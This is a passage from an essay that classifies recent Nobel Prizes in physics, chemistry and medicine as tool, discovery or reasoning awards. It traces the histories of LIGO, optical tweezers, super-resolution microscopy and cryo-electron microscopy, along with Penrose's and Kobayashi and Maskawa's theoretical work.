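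The detector has remained useful since then. *Highlights from the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2025) lists two galaxies identified as neutrino sources, in 2017 and 2022, and the detection of neutrinos from the Milky Way in 2023. These later findings are a good reason to class the award as a tool prize, since the instrument has led to more than the one discovery in the citation.

The Milky Way result is also relevant to classifying the 2024 physics prize, which was awarded for the foundations of machine learning. According to Halzen and Kelley, neural networks increased the sample of one kind of event more than tenfold, which made it possible to identify the galaxy's neutrinos. Neural networks served as a research tool here, though they also have many uses outside science.

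### Chemistry

| Year | Work rewarded | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy | Measuring tool |
| 2015 | How cells repair DNA | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2016 | Molecular machines | Borrowed-tool discovery (product) |
| 2017 | Cryo-electron microscopy | Measuring tool |
| 2018 | ½ directed evolution of enzymes; ½ phage display of peptides and antibodies | Other tool |
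| 2019 | Lithium-ion batteries | Borrowed-tool discovery (product) |
| 2020 | A method for genome editing | Other tool |
| 2021 | Asymmetric organocatalysis | Other tool |
| 2022 | Click chemistry and bioorthogonal chemistry | Other tool |
| 2023 | Quantum dots | Borrowed-tool discovery (product) |
| 2024 | ½ computational protein design; ½ protein structure prediction | Other tool |
| 2025 | Metal–organic frameworks | Borrowed-tool discovery (product) |
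| 2026 | Non-linear effects and autocatalysis in asymmetric synthesis | Borrowed-tool discovery |

Chemistry has the highest share of tool prizes, but only two of its seven tool prizes are for measuring. The other five are for ways of making, altering or predicting molecules.

Four more awards went to products or materials. The metal–organic frameworks of 2025 are crystals full of tiny holes, built from metal ions and carbon-based molecules. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) listed uses for them that include capturing carbon dioxide, harvesting water from desert air and removing PFAS pollutants from water. These are practical uses rather than research techniques. Quantum dots, crystals so small that their size determines their colour, are harder to classify. Biologists use them to label tissue, but their main use is in screens and lamps.

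Kagan and Soai won the 2026 prize for work on molecular handedness. A molecule can have two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Living things generally use only one form of each of the amino acids that make up proteins, while an ordinary reaction in the lab makes equal amounts of both. Drug makers often need just one form, because only that form has the desired effect.

Chemists can favour one mirror-image form of a molecule by using a catalyst that is itself handed. They expected the excess of that form to be proportional to the catalyst's own excess. If a pure catalyst gave a 90% excess, one with a 50% excess of its own should give 45%. In 1986 Kagan found reactions that broke this rule, some of which gave a much larger excess than expected. This is the "non-linear effect" in the citation.

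Soai went further with an autocatalytic reaction, one whose product catalyzes its own formation, so a small excess of one form grows as the reaction proceeds. Soai published the key step in 1995 and in 2003 presented a version that made only one of the two forms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said that no one had done this before and that the work explains how life's one-handedness could have arisen.

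This award is hard to distinguish from the 2021 prize for asymmetric organocatalysis, since both concern handed molecules and help chemists make drugs. The 2021 prize differs because it recognized a general procedure that other chemists apply to their own molecules.

### Medicine

| Year | Work rewarded | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Brain cells that track position | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2015 | ½ therapy against roundworm parasites; ½ therapy against malaria | Borrowed-tool discovery (product) |
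| 2016 | How cells break down and recycle their parts | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2017 | Molecular control of the daily body clock | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2018 | Cancer therapy that releases the immune system's brakes | Borrowed-tool discovery (product) |
| 2019 | How cells sense oxygen | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2020 | Hepatitis C virus | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2021 | Receptors for temperature and touch | Borrowed-tool discovery |
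| 2022 | Genomes of extinct humans | Own-tool discovery |
| 2023 | Chemical changes to mRNA that made vaccines possible | Borrowed-tool discovery (product) |
| 2024 | MicroRNA and its role in controlling genes | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2025 | Peripheral immune tolerance | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2026 | Light-gated ion channels and optogenetics | Other tool |

The 2025 medicine award is typical of the field. Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi identified a type of immune cell that stops other immune cells from attacking the body, and a gene that controls this cell type. They worked mainly with mice and established genetic methods.

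All 13 medicine citations contain the word "discovery" or "discoveries", and this wording could obscure techniques. The 2026 citation nearly obscures one, though Freeman (2026) called the winners inventors in *Inventors of optogenetics win Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*.

Two other awards may involve a hidden technique. Svante Pääbo (2022) had to develop ways to recover tiny amounts of ancient DNA from bones contaminated with bacterial and modern human DNA, and other laboratories now use such methods. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman (2023) found that replacing one component of mRNA with a modified version kept the mRNA from provoking inflammation, a technique vaccine makers could use. Counting both as tool prizes would raise medicine's count from 1 to 3 of 13 awards, still well below physics and chemistry.

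How the committees divide their work probably matters more than wording. Super-resolved microscopy, cryo-electron microscopy, genome editing and the protein programs of 2024 all won chemistry prizes, although their main users are biologists. If those four awards had been given in medicine instead, tools would account for 3 of chemistry's 9 awards and 5 of medicine's 17, nearly equal shares. Medicine's 8% is therefore a poor guide to how much biology depends on new tools.

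### How optogenetics switches nerve cells with light

Optogenetics came out of research on how *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga, swims towards light. Peter Hegemann, who studied this, proposed that the alga's light sensor and ion channel were the same protein, according to the Gairdner Foundation's *Peter Hegemann*.

Georg Nagel tested the idea by putting the algal genes into toad egg cells. The cells produced an electric current when light fell on them, so he concluded that the proteins were light-gated channels, according to the Louis-Jeantet Foundation. Hegemann and Nagel announced the first of these proteins, called channelrhodopsins, in 2002. They reported the second a year later, and it also let sodium and calcium through and worked in mammalian kidney cells, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Karl Deisseroth*.

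Karl Deisseroth saw that the protein could serve as a switch for nerve cells, which works as follows:

1. Researchers insert the gene for channelrhodopsin into a nerve cell. The cell makes the protein and places it in its outer membrane.
2. Blue light strikes the protein and changes its shape.
3. The change opens a channel through the protein, and positive ions flow into the cell.
4. The flow changes the voltage across the membrane. If the change is large enough, the cell fires an action potential, the electrical pulse that nerve cells use as a signal.
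5. When the light goes off, the channel closes and the cell can return to rest.

Gero Miesenböck published a method in 2002, before channelrhodopsin was used this way, that required three fruit-fly genes. A Japan Prize diagram comparing the two shows that in Miesenböck's method, light activates one protein, which acts through others to open a separate channel. Channelrhodopsin needs only one gene because the sensor is also the channel, so it responds much faster. Deisseroth's team made rat nerve cells fire with millisecond precision in 2005, and the technique worked in living mice two years later, according to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026).

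Before optogenetics, researchers could see that certain nerve cells were active during a behaviour, but it was very hard to tell whether those cells caused it. Now they can switch the cells on or off and watch what the animal does. In Karolinska Institutet's *The discovery sheds light on the brain's mysteries* (2026), the neuroscientist Marie Carlén says that Deisseroth shared the technique from the start and that it has spread to thousands of laboratories. Optogenetics clearly counts as a tool, but not a measuring tool, because it controls cells while other equipment records the result.

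### The decisions that move the totals most

Several awards could reasonably go in another class. This table gives the alternative class for each and how many awards each of the three totals would gain or lose.

| Award | Alternative class | Measuring tools | All tools | Tools and own-tool discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2017 and 2026: LIGO, IceCube | Own-tool discoveries | −2 | −2 | 0 |
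| Physics 2018: optical tweezers | Other tool | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Physics 2018: laser pulses | Measuring tool | +½ | 0 | 0 |
| Physics 2024: neural networks | Reasoning | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Chemistry 2018, 2021 and 2022: ways of making molecules | Borrowed-tool discoveries | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Chemistry 2024: protein programs | Reasoning | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Chemistry 2026: handed molecules | Other tool | 0 | +1 | +1 |
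| Medicine 2022: ancient DNA | Measuring tool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Medicine 2023: modified mRNA | Other tool | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Leaving out the three chemistry prizes for ways of making molecules would make the largest change, lowering the share for all tools from 33% to 26%. That seems too strict, because chemists and biologists use these techniques to produce things they then study, much as physicists use a laser to produce light.

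The 2018 physics prize affects only the total for measuring tools. Half of it was for optical tweezers, which hold and move tiny objects with a beam of light, but which biophysicists also use to measure the pull of single molecules. The other half was for a way of producing intense laser pulses, which are used in eye surgery as well as in research. The 2023 physics prize was also for producing light pulses, but it counts as a prize for a measuring tool because the citation gives their purpose as studying electrons.

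If either LIGO or IceCube is reclassified, the other must be too, because their citations are so alike. Reclassifying either of two other physics awards would change only the total that includes discoveries winners made with their own tools. That total would fall by one if the 2022 experiments were classed as work with borrowed tools, and rise by one if the 2025 circuit were classed as the winners' own tool.

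If every case in the table is settled in the same direction, the share ranges from 8% to 18% for measuring tools, 15% to 41% for all tools, and 31% to 49% for tools and own-tool discoveries together. The last range is the narrowest in proportion to its values because it doesn't depend on whether a prize like IceCube's was for the instrument or for what it found.

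## How did four prize-winning instruments come to work?

A count of prizes shows how often new tools win, but not how much of the work behind them was thinking, which software may speed up more easily than building. LIGO, optical tweezers, super-resolution microscopy and cryo-electron microscopy account for 3½ of the 5½ awards for measuring tools since 2014, and the Academy has published a detailed history of each. The time from a published idea to a working instrument ranged from six years for one kind of super-resolution microscope to 43 years for LIGO.

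### LIGO

Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. They are ripples in space that spread out from accelerating masses. A passing wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in the direction at right angles. The strain, written *h*, is the change in a length divided by the length itself. Even when two black holes collide, the strain is only about 10⁻²¹ by the time the wave reaches Earth. LIGO's arms are 4 km long, so each changes by roughly

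$$\Delta L = hL = 10^{-21} \times 4{,}000\ \text{m} = 4 \times 10^{-18}\ \text{m}$$

This is a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

Before LIGO, physicists had only indirect evidence for gravitational waves. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars. Later measurements showed their orbit shrinking at the rate expected if gravitational waves were carrying energy away. Joseph Weber had tried to detect the waves directly with aluminium bars weighing about 1.5 tonnes, which a passing wave should have set ringing. In 1969 he announced that two bars 1,000 km apart had picked up the same signals. Other groups built bars and found nothing, and by the mid-1970s most scientists agreed that nobody could confirm the claim, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Physics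 2017* (2017).

Weber's bars led indirectly to LIGO. In 1966 the physics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Rainer Weiss to teach general relativity, which he hardly knew, and the students wanted to hear about Weber. Weiss (2017), in *LIGO and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*, recalls that he found it hard to picture a wave acting on a metal bar, and spent the weekend before the lecture looking for a simpler measurement. His idea was to time a beam of light travelling between two freely moving masses, once with a wave passing and once without. Two Soviet physicists had published a similar idea a few years earlier, but Weiss didn't know about it.

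A strain of 10⁻²¹ changes the time light takes to cross a 4 km arm by about 10⁻²⁶ seconds, far too little for any clock to measure. The instrument is therefore an interferometer, which compares two light paths. A half-transparent mirror splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two arms at right angles. Mirrors at the far ends send them back to meet where they split. The operators adjust the arms so that the crests of one beam meet the troughs of the other on the way to a light sensor. The beams then cancel, and almost no light reaches the sensor. When a gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the crests and troughs no longer line up exactly, and more light reaches the sensor. Extra mirrors keep the light bouncing inside each arm, which multiplies the effect about 300 times.

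Weiss had the idea over a weekend but took much longer to work out whether it was practical. In *Electromagnetically Coupled Broadband Gravitational Antenna* (1972), he set out a design for a gravitational-wave detector and estimated the disturbances that could hide a signal, including ground vibration, heat in the mirrors and their suspensions, unsteadiness in the laser, and the random arrival of photons. He concluded that a useful search would need an instrument about a kilometre in size.

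The instrument had to detect a movement of 10⁻¹⁸ metres using light with a wavelength of about 10⁻⁶ metres, which meant measuring a trillionth of a wavelength. The ground shakes by about 10⁻⁶ metres even in quiet places, so the mirrors also had to be a trillion times steadier than the ground.

Weiss started building a prototype with 1.5-metre arms, using military research funds. His laboratory withdrew the support in 1974, when both opponents and supporters of the Vietnam War wanted the military to fund only research it needed. Reviewers for other government agencies doubted the method would work. Meanwhile, a German group built a 3-metre prototype and then a 30-metre one. They found remedies for many of the disturbances, including some Weiss had left out of his analysis. A Scottish group under Ronald Drever developed the method LIGO now uses to bounce light inside its arms.

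The theorist Kip Thorne had persuaded the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to set up its own group. In 1983 that group and Weiss's presented a costed plan to the US National Science Foundation, whose governing board approved construction in 1990 at an expected cost of nearly $300 million. Problems with management caused some of the delay. Weiss, Drever and Thorne led the project jointly at first, which a summary of Weiss's oral history at Caltech describes as unworkable. Barry Barish, who had led large projects in particle physics, became director in 1994. Construction of the two sites, in Washington State and Louisiana, finished in 1998.

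The first version of LIGO began taking data in 2002 and never detected a gravitational wave. In their 1989 proposal, the planners had described success as possible with the first version, but had expected a good chance of it only with a later one. That later version, Advanced LIGO, was a $205 million project, according to NSF budget documents. Its designers hung each mirror from a chain of four pendulums, each of which filters out some of the shaking. They also replaced the steel wires that held the mirrors with glass fibres, which reduced the vibration caused by heat. By September 2015 the detectors were about four times as sensitive as the first version, according to a later NSF budget request.

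On 14 September 2015, both sites recorded a signal that rose in pitch for a fifth of a second. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) reports a peak strain of 1.0 × 10⁻²¹ and calculates that noise alone would produce such a signal less than once in 203,000 years. The waves came from the merger of two black holes, of about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass. Nobody had observed a black hole merger before. According to NSF, the detectors had also recorded a merger of two neutron stars by August 2017.

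About a thousand researchers from nearly a hundred institutions belonged to the LIGO collaboration by 2017. The NSF had invested $1.1 billion by then, according to The Tech (2017), MIT's student newspaper.

### Optical tweezers

Kinesin is a protein that carries cargo around a cell by walking along stiff fibres called microtubules. Studying many kinesin molecules at once gave biologists only averages. To measure how long one molecule's step is, or how hard it pulls, they needed to hold on to a single molecule.

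The tool that let them do so came from physics research on the pressure of light. James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1873 that light should push on whatever it hits, but the push is so weak that physicists did not confirm it until the early 1900s, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Physics 2018* (2018). Lasers, which arrived in 1960, made the effect strong enough to use. In 1970 Arthur Ashkin used a laser to move tiny transparent particles through air and water. The beam pushed them forwards, as he intended, and also drew them towards its centre, where the light was brightest. He then trapped a particle between two opposing beams.

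Trapping a particle with one beam was harder, because the light tends to push the particle away. Ashkin first balanced the push against gravity by pointing the beam straight up, but that fails for very small particles, because they weigh too little and the molecules around them knock them about. Focusing the beam sharply with a microscope lens worked better.

A transparent bead acts like a small lens and bends the light passing through it. This changes the light's momentum, so the bead's momentum changes by an equal and opposite amount. If the bead drifts past the focus, it bends the spreading rays so that they point more nearly straight ahead. The light gains forward momentum, and the bead moves back towards the focus. If the bead drifts sideways, the brighter light on the side nearer the centre pulls it back. The backward pull exceeds the light's forward push only when the rays converge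 at a wide angle, so the focusing lens has to be powerful.

Ashkin proposed the single-beam trap for atoms in 1978, and in 1986 he and his colleagues demonstrated it with particles from tens of nanometres to tens of micrometres across. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a micrometre is a thousand nanometres.) He soon trapped viruses and living cells, after switching from a green laser to an infrared one, which damaged them less.

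The trap can also measure force, because near the focus it behaves like a spring:

$$F = kx$$

Here *F* is the force on the bead, *x* is its distance from the centre of the trap, and *k* is the trap's stiffness. Researchers can find the stiffness by moving liquid past the bead at a known speed, since they can calculate the drag. They can then work out the force on the bead from how far it moves. If the stiffness is 0.05 piconewtons per nanometre, a molecule that drags the bead 100 nanometres off centre is pulling with 5 piconewtons. A piconewton is a trillionth of a newton, and a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.

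In 1993 researchers attached a single kinesin molecule to a trapped bead and let it walk along a fixed microtubule. The bead advanced in jumps of 8 nanometres, the length of the microtubule's repeating unit. Such experiments also showed that the molecule can pull with a force of at most about 5 piconewtons. Later instruments, some with two traps, were precise enough to follow the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA as it moved in steps of one letter, or 0.34 nanometres.

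A basic pair of optical tweezers is a fairly simple instrument, unlike LIGO. Learning to track a bead accurately in water at room temperature, where everything jiggles, took longer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers the invention ahead of its time because it couldn't be fully used until the equipment around it improved.

### Super-resolution microscopy

A light microscope turns every point into a small blurred spot, and if two points are too close together, their spots merge. Ernst Abbe published the limit in 1873. In modern notation, the smallest distance *d* at which one can tell two points apart is

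$$d = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\text{NA}}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. With an NA of 1, the limit is 200 nanometres for violet-blue light (λ = 400) and 350 for deep red (λ = 700). An excellent lens with an NA of 1.4 brings it down to about 180 for green light (λ = 500). The bacterium *E. coli* is about 1,000 nanometres long, so a microscope with a 200-nanometre limit can separate only about five points along it. Electron microscopes show much finer detail but are very hard to use on living cells.

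Stefan Hell, Eric Betzig and W. E. Moerner won the 2014 chemistry prize for getting past this limit with fluorescent molecules, which absorb light of one colour and glow in another. Their two methods both control which molecules glow at a given moment.

Hell started from theory. In his method one laser makes the molecules in a spot glow, and the spot can't be smaller than Abbe's limit. A second laser, shaped like a ring with a dark centre, then forces the molecules it hits to give up their energy before they can glow. This is stimulated emission, the process that lasers themselves run on, and it gives the method its name, stimulated emission depletion. Only the molecules in the dark centre go on glowing. The microscope moves this small glowing spot across the sample and builds up a picture. The width of the spot is

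$$d = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\text{NA}\sqrt{1 + I/I_s}}$$

where *I* is the peak intensity of the ring-shaped beam and *I*ₛ is a reference intensity that depends on the fluorescent molecule. With the second beam off, this is Abbe's formula. When the beam is 99 times the reference intensity, the square root is 10, and a 200-nanometre spot shrinks to 20. The formula sets no minimum, although a very intense beam can damage tissue.

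Hell moved from Germany to the University of Turku in Finland in the early 1990s to pursue the idea, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014). The idea was controversial, and Hell recalls in Science News Explores' *Nobel goes for creating the ‘nanoscope’* that other scientists weren't very receptive. In 1994 he and a colleague published the theory, including the conditions an experiment would have to meet. The experiment came in 2000, after Hell returned to Germany and assembled a sophisticated enough microscope. The experiment reduced the blur along the microscope's line of sight from about 500 nanometres to 100.

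Betzig and Moerner's method locates molecules one at a time. In 1989 Moerner and a colleague became the first to detect a single fluorescent molecule inside a solid, in a crystal cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. When only one molecule is glowing, the blur matters much less, because the molecule must be at the centre of the spot. Each photon that arrives gives a rough indication of where the centre is, and averaging over *N* photons improves the precision by the square root of *N*:

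$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 photons, a spot 200 nanometres wide gives the molecule's position to about 20 nanometres. Getting to 2 nanometres takes 10,000 photons.

This works only if the glowing molecules are further apart than Abbe's limit, but a detailed picture needs many molecules packed closely together. In 1995, after leaving academic research, Betzig published a proposal to divide the molecules into groups that a microscope could tell apart, locate the members of each group separately, and combine the positions into one picture, but there was still no good way to make the groups.

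The solution depended on an unplanned discovery. In 1997 Moerner saw single molecules of green fluorescent protein blink and then go dark, and found that light of a different colour could switch them on again. In 2002 Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz and a colleague reported an engineered version that stays dark until violet light activates it. Betzig heard about it when he returned to research, and realised that a weak violet flash would switch on a few random molecules, far enough apart to locate. A second laser would make them glow until they burned out, and then another flash would switch on a few more.

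He and his colleagues published the first pictures made this way in 2006. Two other groups, one led by Xiaowei Zhuang, published similar methods that year. The near-simultaneous results suggest that once suitable molecules existed, several laboratories could complete the remaining steps.

In 2013 Zhuang's group used the technique to show that the protein actin forms rings inside nerve fibres, spaced regularly about 190 nanometres apart. An ordinary light microscope would blur rings this close together. Biologists also use super-resolution microscopes to watch disease-related proteins clump together, according to the Nobel Prize's *How the optical microscope became a nanoscope*.

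### Cryo-electron microscopy

Electrons in a microscope have a far shorter wavelength than visible light, so in principle they can reveal the positions of atoms. But for decades biologists could not use them to see proteins in such detail. Proteins dry out in the vacuum inside an electron microscope, and the electron beam destroys them. A beam weak enough to avoid this damage gives a very faint picture, because most electrons go straight through. X-ray crystallography could locate atoms, but only in proteins that researchers could grow as crystals.

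In 1934, just after Ernst Ruska built the first electron microscope, Ladislaus Marton proposed cooling the samples, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2017* (2017). But water normally freezes into crystals, which scatter electrons so strongly that they hide the sample, and may also distort it. If water cools fast enough, its molecules have no time to line up, and it turns into a glassy solid called vitreous ice. Theory had predicted that such fast cooling was out of reach in practice, but in 1980 two chemists turned tiny drops of liquid water into vitreous ice.

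A year later Jacques Dubochet and Alasdair McDowall found a way to make a thin film of vitreous ice for an electron microscope. They sprayed water onto a small grid and plunged it into liquid ethane or propane at about −190 °C. The film then had to stay below −160 °C, because the ice would crystallise if it warmed to about −140 °C. By 1984 Dubochet's group could make films just thick enough to hold a single layer of viruses, and the group's pictures had impressive contrast.

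Joachim Frank worked on the problem of faint images. One image of a protein taken with a weak beam is mostly noise, but a sample contains thousands of copies of the same protein. When a computer lines up the images and adds them, the protein's features reinforce each other while the random noise partly cancels. Averaging 10,000 images reduces the noise about 100-fold. Lining up the images is hard because the copies lie at random angles, and the computer has to work out each one's position and angle from an image in which the protein is barely visible.

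In 1977 Frank and a colleague calculated that a computer could locate the molecules even in images made with a harmless dose of electrons. In 1981 he and Marin van Heel published a method for sorting the images by view. By 1987 Frank and Michael Radermacher could combine the different views into a three-dimensional shape.

In 1990 Richard Henderson and his colleagues used electron microscopy to produce a model of the protein bacteriorhodopsin detailed enough to show where its amino acid side chains lay. The protein formed flat crystals, which made averaging the images much easier. They still had to use several microscopes around the world, none of which was good enough in every respect. In 1995 Henderson calculated that electron microscopy should reach a resolution of about 3 ångströms (0.3 nanometres) without crystals, by averaging images of some 10,000 copies of a large enough protein.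 Neighbouring atoms in a protein are typically one to two ångströms apart.

Researchers could not achieve this with the cameras of the time. Electronic cameras turned the electrons into light before recording them, which added noise, so many researchers preferred photographic film. Direct electron detectors record the electrons themselves, with less noise than film. They are also fast enough to take a short video of the sample, which lets a computer correct for the sample's movement while the beam is on. Researchers reported early versions in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers made them widely available in 2012 and 2013. Better software and steadier microscopes also helped.

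Resolution then improved quickly. For proteins that don't form crystals, it had usually been a few nanometres (tens of ångströms), enough to show only a blob. Models of one group of proteins that helps cells produce energy improved from about 20 ångströms in 2011 to about 6 in 2016. Also in 2016, researchers reached 1.8 ångströms for another protein, glutamate dehydrogenase. In 2020, two research teams reached about 1.2 ångströms with an unusually stable protein, which was enough to distinguish individual atoms.

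One of the first results was the structure of TRPV1, published in 2013. This protein sits in the membrane of nerve cells and responds to heat and to the active ingredient of chilli peppers. David Julius, who shared the 2021 medicine prize for discovering such receptors, helped determine the structure.

### Time spent on thinking and on building

The table divides each instrument's history into the periods before and after someone published a workable idea. The 2014 prize recognized two microscopy methods, which have separate rows.

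| Tool | Conception and analysis | Building, funding and trial |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO | 6 years: 1966 thought experiment to 1972 noise analysis | 43 years: to the 2015 detection |
| Optical tweezers | 8 years: 1970 experiments to 1978 proposal | 8 years: to the 1986 trap |
| Hell's depletion method | About 4 years: early 1990s to 1994 theory | 6 years: to the 2000 experiment |
| Betzig and Moerner's localisation method | About 2 years: Betzig's 1993 experiments to 1995 proposal | 11 years: to the 2006 pictures |
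| Cryo-electron microscopy | About 12 years: work on image averaging, 1975 to 1987 | 32 years: ice film in 1981 to TRPV1 in 2013, partly overlapping |

The table shows calendar years, not hours of work, and its columns overlap. Weiss spent long stretches of his six years on other things. The building years also included a lot of thinking, such as devising the German group's remedies for noise. Ashkin's eight years of conception began with an experiment, and he might not have thought of the trap without it. The table also leaves out tools that never worked, such as the detectors like Weber's that about a dozen groups built, so it makes good ideas look more reliable than they were.

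The main constraint on both optical tweezers and Hell's depletion method was probably working out the idea. Lasers and good microscope lenses existed by 1970, so someone who understood the forces light exerts well enough might have built the single-beam trap years before 1986. Physicists had understood stimulated emission since before the first laser, but Abbe's limit had stood for more than a century and few people thought it worth trying to overcome. A clever theorist might well have proposed Hell's method in the 1980s, though building it would still have required suitable lasers.

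LIGO's long theoretical delay came before anyone designed the instrument. Physicists argued until the late 1950s about whether gravitational waves were real and carried energy. In 1936 Einstein submitted a paper claiming that they didn't exist, but a referee found serious mistakes in it. The dispute lasted about as long as it later took to get from Weiss's report to the detection.

After 1972 the main obstacles were money, management and engineering. It took 18 years to get approval for construction and another 25 to build the detectors and make them sensitive enough. A more complete analysis at the start might have avoided some of the work on prototypes, but probably not most of it. The German 30-metre prototype helped persuade sceptics who had not been convinced by calculations that the method would work on a larger scale.

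Betzig had the right idea in 1995 but lacked a suitable molecule. More thought would probably not have helped much, since Moerner was surprised when the green protein switched back on. A systematic laboratory search for switchable molecules might have found one sooner.

Cryo-electron microscopy had to wait for both mathematics and equipment. Better cameras would not have been enough until Frank developed his mathematics. Theory about vitreous ice, however, was a hindrance, and an experiment had to correct it. By 1995 Henderson's analysis was well ahead of the equipment, and the field waited about 17 more years for good detectors. Some of that wait may have been avoidable, because researchers in other fields, including astronomy, were already using the same kind of sensor.

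## Which prizes came from reasoning or existing data?

Some Nobel Prizes have rewarded pure reasoning, and others have rewarded new thinking about other people's measurements, but instruments played a part in even the most theoretical work. Theorists' ideas mostly came first and were tested with instruments later, while the work on the double helix and AlphaFold started from existing measurements.

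### Penrose's theorem about black holes

Roger Penrose's half of the 2020 physics prize is about as close to pure reasoning as a Nobel Prize gets. In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder used general relativity to calculate how a cloud of matter collapses under its own gravity. Their cloud shrank to a singularity, a point of infinite density, but they had assumed it was perfectly round and had no pressure. Real matter is lumpy, and many physicists suspected that it might bounce back out. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Theoretical foundation for black holes and the supermassive compact object* (2020), Evgeny Lifshitz and Isaak Khalatnikov claimed in 1963 that singularities don't form under realistic conditions.

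Penrose (2020), in *Black Holes, Cosmology and Space-Time Singularities*, recalls that he first wondered about a general theorem after a lecture in January 1959, but had no idea how to prove one. He returned to the question in earnest after astronomers discovered quasars. In 1963 Maarten Schmidt showed that one of these starlike objects, 3C 273, lay far outside our galaxy and had to be about a thousand times as bright as the entire galaxy. Some quasars also flickered within days or hours, so they had to be tiny compared with a galaxy. A gigantic collapse was one possible source of so much power. Penrose's 1965 paper containing the proof, *Gravitational Collapse and Space-Time Singularities*, opens with the discovery of quasars.

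Penrose's key idea was the trapped surface. If every point of a closed surface, such as a sphere, emits a flash of light at the same moment, the outgoing light normally spreads over a growing area while the ingoing light converges. Around a sufficiently concentrated mass, gravity bends light so strongly that both converge, and the surface is called trapped. Penrose proved that in general relativity, once a trapped surface exists, the collapse must end in a singularity, as long as matter has positive energy. The proof doesn't assume that the matter is spherical, and small irregularities don't destroy a trapped surface, so unevenness doesn't prevent a singularity.

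Penrose's proof uses no measurements of quasars, so a mathematician who knew general relativity and enough topology could in principle have found it decades earlier. Telescope observations gave Penrose a reason to work on the problem, which is a much weaker kind of dependence than LIGO's on its lasers and mirrors.

The theorem is about what relativity implies, so it couldn't show that black holes exist. The evidence that they do came from the orbits of stars at the centre of our galaxy, from LIGO, and from the Event Horizon Telescope's 2019 picture of the centre of another galaxy, M87. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences still considers it an open question how closely real black holes match the theory.

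### Kobayashi, Maskawa and the missing quarks

Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa shared half of the 2008 physics prize for explaining an unexpected experimental result. Physicists had assumed that the laws of nature would stay the same if one swapped every particle for its antiparticle and left for right, which is called CP symmetry. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and two colleagues found that an unstable particle, the long-lived neutral K meson, sometimes decays into two pions, which the symmetry forbids. *CP Symmetry Violation* (Cronin, 1980) reported that this happened in about 0.2% of the decays that produced charged particles.

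That result was nearly missed. *The Curious Early History of CKM Matrix* (Olsen, 2023) describes a low-priority experiment, meant to investigate something else, that used a plastic bag of helium instead of a vacuum chamber. The signal was about 45 events, roughly ten of which came from another process. If the forbidden decay had been much rarer, the result would have been ambiguous.

Kobayashi and Maskawa asked whether the new theory of the weak force could accommodate the violation. In that theory a grid of numbers, or matrix, describes how quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, turn into one another. CP violation can arise if the matrix contains a complex number whose phase, or angle, doesn't merely reflect a choice of notation. For *n* pairs of quarks, the matrix has *n*² independent real numbers. Physicists can remove 2*n* − 1 of these by relabelling the quarks, and another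 *n*(*n* − 1)/2 are ordinary rotation angles. The number of phases left is

$$n^2 - (2n-1) - \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}$$

Four quarks can't break the symmetry in this way because two pairs leave no complex phase, but six can because three pairs leave one.

Physicists generally recognised only three quarks at the time, but Kobayashi and Maskawa already believed in a fourth because of a measurement that few people outside Japan took seriously. In 1970 Kiyoshi Niu's team had flown photographic emulsion, which records the tracks of charged particles, on a cargo aircraft to catch cosmic rays. One collision produced short-lived particles that matched no known type. Theorists in Nagoya concluded that these contained the fourth quark, nearly three years before American laboratories announced its discovery in 1974.

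*CP-Violation in the Renormalizable Theory of Weak Interaction* (Kobayashi and Maskawa, 1973) showed that four quarks were not enough to explain CP violation without some further addition. It then listed several possible additions, including new fields and, on the last page, a six-quark model. According to Olsen, other physicists cited the paper twice in the next two and a half years.

Experimenters then found the fifth quark in 1977 and the sixth in 1995. In 2001 physicists using the BaBar detector in California and the Belle detector in Japan observed broken symmetry in other particles, as the theory predicted, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2008). Reasoning had produced a short list of explanations, but physicists needed accelerators to choose between them, and more thought in 1973 probably would not have shown which was right.

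### Why theorists wait for their prizes

The physics committee has good reason to wait for experiments, because a theory can be consistent and still be wrong about nature. The Higgs mechanism is a well-documented case of this wait. The European Physical Society's *Nobel Prize in Physics 2013 to François Englert and Peter Higgs* (2013) recounts how, in 1964, Englert and Robert Brout, and separately Higgs, proposed a way for elementary particles to acquire mass. They proposed that a field fills all of space and that particles that interact with it have mass. A ripple in the field would be a new particle, now called the Higgs boson. The theory didn't predict the boson's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range.

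On 4 July 2012 CERN announced that two teams at its Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, had found a particle of the expected kind. Englert and Higgs won the prize fifteen months later. Brout was ineligible because he had died in 2011. In its citation, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2013) named both experiments and said their discovery of the particle had confirmed the mechanism.

| Theory | Published | Main supporting observations | Prize | Wait |
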